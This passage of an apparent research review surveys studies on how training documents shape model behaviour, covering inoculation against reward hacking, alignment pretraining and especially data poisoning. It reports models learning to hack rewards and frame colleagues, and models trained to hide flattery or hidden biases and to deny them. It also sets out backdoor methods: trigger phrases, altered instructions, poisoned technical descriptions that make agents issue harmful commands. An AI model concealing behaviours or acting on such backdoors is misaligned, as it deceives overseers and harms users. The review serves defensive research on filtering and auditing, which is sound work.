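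Golechha and colleagues also compared a prompt with documents whose message matched it more closely. They described three hacks either in the system prompt or in about 70,000 documents that neither stressed nor played down any connection between hacking and misalignment. All four models learned to hack in most runs with the prompt, but only the two Olmo models did after training on the documents. This table shows how often the Olmo models framed a colleague after learning to hack.

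| Model | Hacks described in the prompt | Hacks described in documents, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo, 7 billion parameters | 18% | 65% and 39% |
| Olmo, 32 billion parameters | 27% | 25% and 15% |

The smaller model became more misaligned when trained on the documents than when given the prompt, but the larger one did not. The comparison isn't exact, because the prompt also told the models not to use the hacks, and the two sets of runs started from different versions of each model. Still, it suggests that moving the same facts from a prompt to documents can change both whether a model learns to hack and how it behaves afterwards.

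### A new word with a meaning from documents

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) combined documents with a prompt in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model, then trained it on about 300 million tokens of documents explaining that AI systems may misbehave in the "quarantine" context marked by this token, and behave normally elsewhere. Most of the documents also contained a sample of the bad behaviour. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token.

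Using documents to give a new token meaning should work if documents are good at creating new associations, because the token has no old ones. The token also gives the model something to condition on, which Jose and Stastny's documents lacked. Without the documents, the token would be of little use, because *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) points out that semantically meaningless inoculation prompts were not very effective in earlier work.

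With this method, the model gave risky advice in 21% of its answers, compared with 49% for a model that had the same system prompts but no documents and no special token. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. An ordinary inoculation prompt prevented more of the risky advice and did about as well on the broader tests.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which makes their work easier to compare with Jose and Stastny's. When they rewarded the model only for dangerous advice, the method kept misalignment near zero in every run, but the inoculation prompt failed in at least one run. The prompt did better when the model also had to follow formatting instructions.

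Documents can contribute to inoculation when they introduce a new idea and the training prompt refers to it. But some of the benefit depended little on the documents' content about misbehaviour. Documents about unsafe AI lowered misalignment by an average of 31.5 points on risky advice and about 20 points on the broader tests. Documents about harmless quirks in the special context, such as relating every question to baking, still lowered it by about 9 and 13 points respectively. Perhaps the model simply learned that behaviour in this context doesn't carry over to others.

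More documents didn't reliably help. Misalignment was lowest with 300 million tokens and higher with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models may struggle to learn negated or conditional statements from documents, so with enough repetition the examples of misbehaviour outweigh the condition attached to them. The same weakness could explain why Jose and Stastny's documents backfired.

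The risky behaviour also appeared outside the special context. When the researchers told the model that it was "in quarantine mode", using the ordinary English word, it gave risky advice 51% of the time. The same prompt had no such effect before the fine-tuning on risky advice. The method did not work consistently in a smaller model of the same family, and it worked only partly in a larger one.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

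The clearest evidence that documents can improve a model's behaviour comes from pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. In one version, about 1% of the text was generated documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes situations and chose the aligned action. Another version had documents in which the AI systems chose the misaligned action.

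The test put the model in the position of an AI assistant and offered it two actions, one of them misaligned. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned one. The researchers had generated documents about situations similar to those in the first set of questions, nearly 3,000 per question on average, but none for the second set.

| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
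|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 40% to 6% is more convincing than the drop from 45% to 9%, because the model couldn't have picked up the answers from documents about the same situations. The documents about misaligned AI had a much smaller effect, which disappeared on the second set of questions. Later training to make the models helpful and safe didn't remove the advantage of the documents about aligned AI. With a system prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained on those documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

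These results seem to conflict with Jose and Stastny's, because the documents overcame some expectation of misbehaviour that the models had already learned from ordinary text. The amount of text is one difference. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens, although most of the benefit remained when they added documents only during the last tenth of training.

The more important difference is probably the training that came afterwards. Tice and colleagues measured how the model expected an AI assistant to act, and none of the later training taught it a bad habit. Jose and Stastny's documents also changed the model's answers to questions about AI behaviour, but the documents failed when the researchers trained the model to cheat and looked at what else it learned. Nobody has shown that the documents about aligned AI would pass that test.

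The main experiments didn't include a model with these documents in its prompt, so the results don't show whether pretraining on the documents was necessary. The system prompt asking for good behaviour was a general instruction and didn't repeat the documents' message. Many of the documents also told stories in which an AI acted well, so they were partly demonstrations.

### Documents about the people who use AI

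A description can also affect behaviour that it doesn't mention. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of Qwen3-32B on documents about people who use AI assistants. They wrote four versions of each document, with the same task and setting but different motives for the users: mostly to help others, mostly to exploit others, to pursue legitimate self-interest, or simply to get a task done.

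The researchers then had the models play a trust game. A model starts with $10 and can send some of it to another player. The game triples the amount sent, and the other player decides how much to return. After seeing a record of ten exchanges in which the other player had returned very little, the model trained on documents about exploitative users sent a person 8 cents on average. It sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided the return. The model trained on documents about helpful users sent $4.30 to the person and $5.40 to the device. The documents had therefore made the first model distrustful of people rather than unwilling to send money in general.

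The same model also behaved worse itself. In a simulation, five agents shared a lake and had to avoid catching so many fish that the stock collapsed. Groups of five unmodified models sustained the stock for all 12 months. When Kumar and colleagues replaced one agent with the model trained on documents about exploitative users, none of 15 groups lasted that long, compared with 14 of 15 when the replacement was the model trained on documents about helpful users. The documents were about human users, but the model had apparently adopted some of the conduct they described.

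When the documents made up only 1% of the training tokens, the model agreed with claims that users are exploitative 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on web text alone. Its stated view of users had been fairly favourable before, so this is another case where documents changed an existing expectation. Perhaps that expectation was much weaker than the link between cheating and bad character.

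Kumar and colleagues also trained a model on Tice and colleagues' documents about misaligned AI. This model agreed with the claims about exploitative users only 8% of the time, and 5 of 15 groups with one agent using it kept the lake going. The effects therefore depended on what the documents described, not just on their negative tone.

The main experiments didn't put these documents in a prompt either, but they did test whether evidence in a prompt could change the model's view of a particular user. A history of exploitative requests made the other models more suspicious of requests that could have had a good or a bad purpose, but it didn't affect the model trained on exploitative users. That model already suspected 99% of the ambiguous requests and could hardly become more suspicious, so this isn't good evidence that documents make a model ignore its prompt.

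### Descriptions that help a model learn later

*Out-of-Context Abduction* tested the combined effect of descriptions in training data and demonstrations in a prompt. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 300 questions and answers about each of three fictional chatbots, including Pangolin, which replies in German. They then showed it a conversation in which the assistant had replied in German, and asked for its name. It answered "Pangolin" at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% when there were no German replies.

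GPT-4o identified only one of the three chatbots, Pangolin, from examples of its behaviour, and GPT-4o mini identified none. Even GPT-4o's one success is modest, because it already called itself Pangolin half of the time without any evidence.

The descriptions helped GPT-4o learn the chatbot Axolotl's vowel-heavy style faster, but they didn't help GPT-4o mini. It is unclear how they helped GPT-4o. After the second round of training, GPT-4o became less likely to identify itself as Axolotl, while its style kept getting closer to Axolotl's. If recognizing the chatbot had driven the improvement, GPT-4o should probably have become more likely to identify itself as Axolotl too.

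The researchers put descriptions of the chatbots in a prompt only to produce the example replies. They kept the replies that best fitted the description, so these replies provide little evidence of how well a description works in a prompt compared with in training data.

### When later training disagrees

If documents are good at teaching new associations, those associations should at least hold up in an invented world, where pretraining has left nothing to override. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested this in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The models learned from documents about AI clerks who assign ships' crews to trading runs. In one version the clerks follow a charter of fairness rules, and in another they choose the cheapest crew.

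The researchers next fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 8,192 examples where both principles led to the same choice. In new cases where the principles conflicted, the model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The documents determined which principle the models learned from ambiguous examples, as in the experiment on consequentialism.

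Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the other principle. The charter model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. The 164 examples outweighed 190 million tokens of documents, but they were the only examples that could distinguish between the two principles, and all of them contradicted the documents. The other 8,028 fitted either principle, so the effect is less surprising than the 2% figure suggests.

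When the researchers asked the charter model about its rules, it knew and endorsed them about as often as before, but its behaviour followed the later training. The same happened with Jose and Stastny's model. Two studies with very different set-ups have now found this, so a model's answers about a belief are poor evidence of what it will learn from further training. The fictional setting also shows that a new association can be fragile, even if documents create it easily.

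The documents' effect also depended on the training method that followed. In a Gemma model with 26 billion parameters, documents about the charter raised charter-following by 34 points when the next stage was supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points when it was reinforcement learning without written reasoning. A version that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

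Descriptions also worked poorly for rules that the fine-tuning examples didn't cover. Documents about the charter raised GLM's compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53%, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's from 26% to 37%. Many of these documents contained worked examples of the rules. When Baines and colleagues replaced the examples of those two rules with the same amount of pure description, both models improved less. Most of these figures come from a single training run. The main experiments never put the charter in the prompt, so they don't show whether the models struggled to recall the rules or to apply them.

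## What poisoning experiments show about lessons drawn from prompts

In at least some settings, poisoning experiments contradict three expectations about poisoned training data that someone might form from the prompt studies alone: that wrong labels do little harm, that good examples outweigh a few bad ones, and that instructions matter less than examples. The prompt studies might also lead someone to expect larger models to be safer because they know the task better, but the poisoning results on model size are mixed and give little reason to think so.

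### Wrong labels with a trigger

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, trained T5 models on ten sentiment and toxicity datasets, with about 500 examples from each. They included 100 poisoned examples, roughly 2% of the total, which were negative texts that contained a chosen phrase and were labelled positive. When they inserted the phrase into negative texts from 13 other datasets, a 3-billion-parameter model labelled 92.8% of them positive. Its accuracy on ordinary texts didn't change.

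Every prompt, in training and testing, also contained a correct definition of the task and two correct worked examples. Similar material may have made up for the stripped definitions in Kung and Peng's experiments. The definition and examples didn't protect the model here, because it was trained to produce the wrong labels, which always appeared with the phrase.

The attack also worked with correct labels, so checking the labels would not have exposed it. When the 100 poisoned examples were correctly labeled positive texts containing the phrase, the model misclassified 55.6% of the negative test texts. With 400 such examples, it misclassified 77.6%.

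In another experiment, Wan and colleagues tried to disrupt every kind of task whenever the phrase appeared. Scores fell by an average of 39.3 points when the poisoned examples all followed one rule for the wrong output, and by 20.0 points when each had a random word as its output. An unpoisoned model lost about 8 points when the phrase was inserted. Beyond that loss, the consistent poison did between two and three times as much damage as the random poison. The comparison isn't perfect, because the model could copy the consistent output from the input, which may have made it easier to learn.

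Random labels are a poor model of an attack because an attacker wants a particular behaviour, and the poison has to connect it to something the model can recognize. Flipped labels are a closer parallel, since they also contain a rule.

Even prompt experiments with flipped labels usually leave out the trigger. Every example follows the flipped rule, and training on such data would ruin a model's ordinary accuracy. A prompt would imitate poisoning better if it mixed normal examples with marked ones that follow a different rule. Berczi and colleagues built such a prompt with tagged facts about Hitler, and it created a backdoor.

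Poison can also be random in one respect and consistent in another. Souly and colleagues poisoned training data with documents in which gibberish always followed a trigger, though each document contained different random gibberish. The models learned to produce gibberish after the trigger.

### Why a small share isn't outvoted

In a few-shot prompt for one task, all the examples bear on the same question, so correct labels can outweigh a few wrong ones. A trigger changes this. Suppose $m$ poisoned examples pair the trigger with the attacker's output, and $n$ clean examples contain the trigger with some other output. If the model can recognize the trigger, the earlier loss calculation implies that training pushes the probability of the attacker's output, when the trigger is present, towards

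$$\frac{m}{m+n}.$$

This expression doesn't include the size of the rest of the dataset. If no clean example contains the trigger, the target is 1, whether there are a thousand other documents or a billion.

The formula gives only the direction of training, not the number of examples a model needs to learn the connection. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, 250 documents were enough to install the gibberish backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

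The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, when Llama 3.1 8B was trained to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The amount of harmless data varied from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, but the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

However, the figure of 250 applies to a very simple behaviour, and it comes from models that had finished pretraining but not the later stages that turn them into assistants. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

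In a follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harder behaviour through the whole training process. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens of web text, including some poison, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by writing computer commands. The backdoor was meant to make an agent issue a harmful command when it encountered a trigger. They gave the agent 32 tries at each test prompt and counted the attack as successful if it issued the command at least once.

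In one set of runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, the attack succeeded on 20% of prompts with about 500,000 poisoned documents (0.1% of the tokens) and on 1.4% with 2,500. These figures are rough, because each comes from a single run and the average over three runs with the larger number of documents was only 10.5%. Still, 2,500 documents had only a small effect, even though that is ten times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed. The number of documents an attacker needs evidently depends a lot on the behaviour.

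Fine-tuning can require far fewer examples. In *PoisonForge* (2026), ten poisoned examples made instruction-tuned models mention chosen people, places or years when performing a particular task. The attack succeeded 21% to 58% of the time on average across 12 models, depending on the setting. When the target was years in general, the poison contained seven different years, but the models produced an average of 39 different ones. They had learned the category, so searching their outputs for the exact years in the poison would have missed most of the effect.

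### Altered instructions with correct labels

In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested instructions that predict the answer, unlike Webson and Pavlick's irrelevant ones. They changed the instructions on as little as 1% of the training examples, choosing examples that already had the label the attacker wanted, and left the texts and labels unchanged.

The table shows results for FLAN-T5, averaged over four classification datasets. Success is how often the model gave the attacker's label to test items that had a different correct label.

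| Change to the poisoned training examples | Average success |
|---|---|
| Fixed sentence added to the text being classified | 21% |
| Same sentence added to the instruction | 36% |
| Same sentence in place of the instruction | 66% |
| Irrelevant remark in place of the instruction | 80% |
| Plausible new instruction in place of the old one | 95% |
| Best of five attacks on the text being classified | 46% |

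Xu and colleagues emphasize the gap between 95% and 46%, but the top three rows are a fairer comparison because they use the same sentence. Moving that sentence from the text to the instruction made the attack somewhat more successful, and removing the original instruction had a larger effect. The irrelevant remark reached 96% to 100% on three datasets but only 28% on the fourth, which was about emotions in tweets. Accuracy on clean test data stayed about the same throughout.

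This result also shows a limit of the earlier argument that correct answers protect a model. They stop it from learning a wrong rule only if that rule sometimes gives wrong answers in training. The argument was based on how much an instruction adds once the model has the rest of the input, which is almost nothing here because the text already determines the correct label. But a model can reach the same low loss by using either the instruction or the text, and recognizing a particular instruction is easier than judging a film review.

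Adding two clean examples per label to the prompt of a poisoned Llama 2 70B reduced the attack's success rate on film reviews from 96.5% to 48.6%. So the lesson that good examples can outweigh a bad instruction partly holds, but the defence is weak, since the attack still succeeded about half the time.

The backdoor's success rate stayed at 74% or higher after further fine-tuning on other datasets. Retraining on random labels did remove the backdoor but greatly reduced normal performance, which fits the earlier loss calculation for random labels.

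### Descriptions that outperformed demonstrations

Hu and colleagues directly compared descriptions and demonstrations as poison in training data, and found that descriptions were more dangerous. Someone who expects examples to matter more than instructions in prompts might have predicted the reverse, and the small effects of descriptions that Meinke and Evans measured also suggested it.

The demonstrations were conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. The descriptions were ordinary technical documents stating that the trigger leads to the command. Poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data in both cases. The next table shows the attack's success on the 4-billion-parameter model after all the clean training.

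| Trigger | Descriptions | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text that a user's request might contain | 92.7% | 3.2% |
| Rare string planted in material the agent reads | 10.5% | 0.0% |

The 92.7% is less alarming than it sounds, because the agent had 32 attempts at each prompt. An average success rate of about 8% per attempt could produce it. By the same calculation, 3.2% corresponds to about 0.1% per attempt, so the gap between descriptions and demonstrations is still very large.

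Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations can overwrite the pattern of response that demonstrations teach, but don't correct the belief that descriptions teach. This is plausible, but two features of the design also favoured the descriptions. The demonstrations used many chat formats, but not the one the developer later used, because an outside attacker wouldn't know which that was. And the descriptions contained the exact command, so unlike the descriptions of Pangolin, they trained the model on the text it would later output. Whether descriptions can implant a behaviour other than outputting a fixed piece of text is an open question.

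The result also need not conflict with the study by Baines and colleagues. A few later examples outweighed the documents in that study, but those examples directly contradicted the documents. The clean training here wasn't designed to contradict the backdoor, and an ordinary developer's wouldn't be either. Tice and colleagues likewise found that the effect of documents lasted through later training that didn't oppose it.

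### Larger models

Larger models are often better at following flipped labels, so the prompt studies gave little reason to expect them to be safer, and the results of the poisoning experiments vary.

| Study | Measure | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Points lost on any task when the phrase appears | 36.9 (770 million parameters) | 25.0 (11 billion) |
| Hu and colleagues | Success with descriptions and an ordinary trigger | 13.1% (0.6 billion) | 92.7% (4 billion) |
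| Graf and colleagues | Shift in preference after clean fine-tuning | 7.4 points (65 million) | 2.6 points (1.3 billion) |

Wan and colleagues found the opposite of the first row on the sentiment and toxicity tasks, where the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many errors as the 770-million-parameter one. Banerjee and Aarne also cite a study of 24 models in which larger models learned harmful behaviour more quickly from small amounts of poisoned data.

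The last row contains the main evidence on the other side. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival. At the highest dose, pretraining shifted the preferences of all five models by about 20 points. Clean fine-tuning then removed more of the shift in larger models, with about 40% remaining in the smallest and less than 15% in the two largest.

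The larger models in this study were trained on more poison, because the training data grew with model size while the poisoned share stayed fixed. That makes the decline more striking. But the poison in each run consisted of only 40 short exchanges. At the highest dose, the largest model must have been trained on each one thousands of times, so it may have memorized the wording without forming a general preference. The poison also had no trigger, and ordinary fine-tuning may change a preference that affects ordinary answers more easily than one that appears only after a trigger.

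A model's sensitivity to poison depends on how much it has been trained as well as on its size. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) tested four model sizes at several points in pretraining and found that sensitivity changed during training. However, it measured general damage to predictions on clean text, not backdoors.

None of these studies pretrained a poisoned model close to the size of today's best ones. For behaviour tied to a trigger, the evidence mostly suggests that larger models are as easy to poison as smaller ones, or easier. For general preferences, larger models may recover better.

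### Hidden behaviours from transcripts and from documents

An attacker's choice between descriptions and demonstrations also affects how easily someone can find the behaviour afterwards. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, gave versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring one country's interests. They did this in two ways:

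- **Transcripts:** 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Only the assistant's messages carried loss.
- **Documents:** 40,000 generated documents about fictional tests in which researchers had observed the behaviour.

They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. One used only examples of good concealment, and the other also penalized examples of confession. This made 56 models in all.

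Every finished model, whether trained on transcripts or documents, showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. But the finished models are a poor test of which works better, because the training against confession also included conversations that showed the behaviour, so the models trained on documents had seen demonstrations too.

Models trained on documents and models trained on transcripts differed more clearly in how often they admitted their behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues report that before the training against confession, the document-trained models admitted it on about 51% of test prompts and the transcript-trained models on about 9%. After the stronger training against confession, the rates were about 2% and 1%. A model that has read descriptions of its behaviour can repeat them, but a little further training stops it from doing so when asked.

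A language model acting as an automated auditor then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Averaged over 13 sets of tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which were trained on transcripts and had the stronger training against confession.

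That comparison changes two things at once. The auditor succeeded about 40% of the time on document models and about 34% on transcript models when both had the weaker training against confession and it could use only ordinary conversation. Most of the advantage on document models came from particular tools. The best one had the model continue many pieces of plain text outside the chat format, which raised success to 86.6% with the weaker training and 82.6% with the stronger training. On transcript models with the stronger training, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points.

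*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports a similar difference. A method that analyses how fine-tuning changed a model's weights worked much better than earlier methods on models trained on documents, but hardly helped with models trained on transcripts.

Descriptions may therefore be harder to spot in the training data but easier to detect in the trained model. It would be risky to rely on this easier detection, because the AuditBench documents made up an entire fine-tuning set, and such narrow training can leave unusually clear traces. A few thousand documents in a huge pretraining corpus might not leave such clear traces, and an auditor who never used the trigger would have less evidence.

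### What to filter and what to test

Developers should look for more than wrong answers, because the poison in these experiments included correctly labelled examples, altered instructions and technical prose. A filter that searches only for suspicious conversations would miss the descriptions that worked best in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

A filter also has to catch nearly all the poison. If 2,500 poisoned documents reach a developer and a filter removes 90% of them, 250 remain, which was enough to create the gibberish backdoor. Graf and colleagues estimate that about 0.13% of crawled pages could carry planted comments into the final training data, even after standard filtering. They recommend treating comments separately from a page's main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different dates. These checks depend on where text came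 from, so they could catch poison that looks harmless.

Filtering by content has had partial success. Wan and colleagues removed the 6.3% of training examples with the highest loss, which eliminated half of the poison. After retraining, errors on texts with the phrase fell from 92.8% to 35.2%, and ordinary accuracy fell by 3 points. But the loss had to be measured early, because after six passes through the data the model had learned the poison, and removing half of it would have required discarding 53.2% of the training set. Wan and colleagues also tested this filter only on wrong labels, which should have higher loss than correct ones.

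Standard capability tests are almost useless for finding backdoors. On Hu and colleagues' benchmarks after pretraining, poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and clean ones 58.3%. Testing for the backdoored behaviour at that stage would also have been misleading, because the attack's success rate stayed low until clean fine-tuning taught the models the chat format. Developers need to test the finished model, many times per prompt and with several kinds of tool, including ones that work outside the chat format.

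Since nobody can try every trigger, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to watch what a deployed agent does. A developer can limit an agent's permissions, run it in an isolated environment and require human approval for risky commands. These measures don't require knowing the trigger, but they suit agents that take visible actions better than models that give subtly biased advice. Banerjee and Aarne combine such monitoring with data checks, model audits and protection of the systems used for training, because they assume each will sometimes fail.

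Testing suspicious data in a prompt takes little compute, so it is worth doing, and a bad result is a good reason to investigate. But a good result is weak evidence that the data is safe if the test used random errors or included the suspicious text with every example, because neither gives the model a trigger to learn. Even a better-designed test may fail for planted documents, since Jiao and colleagues found almost no relation between the effect of ordinary pretraining text in a prompt and its effect in training. A trial training run on a small model is more direct, but it can also miss poisoning that would affect a larger one. With the same share of poisoned descriptions, the attack succeeded on 93% of prompts in a model with 4 billion parameters but on only 13% in one with 0.6 billion.
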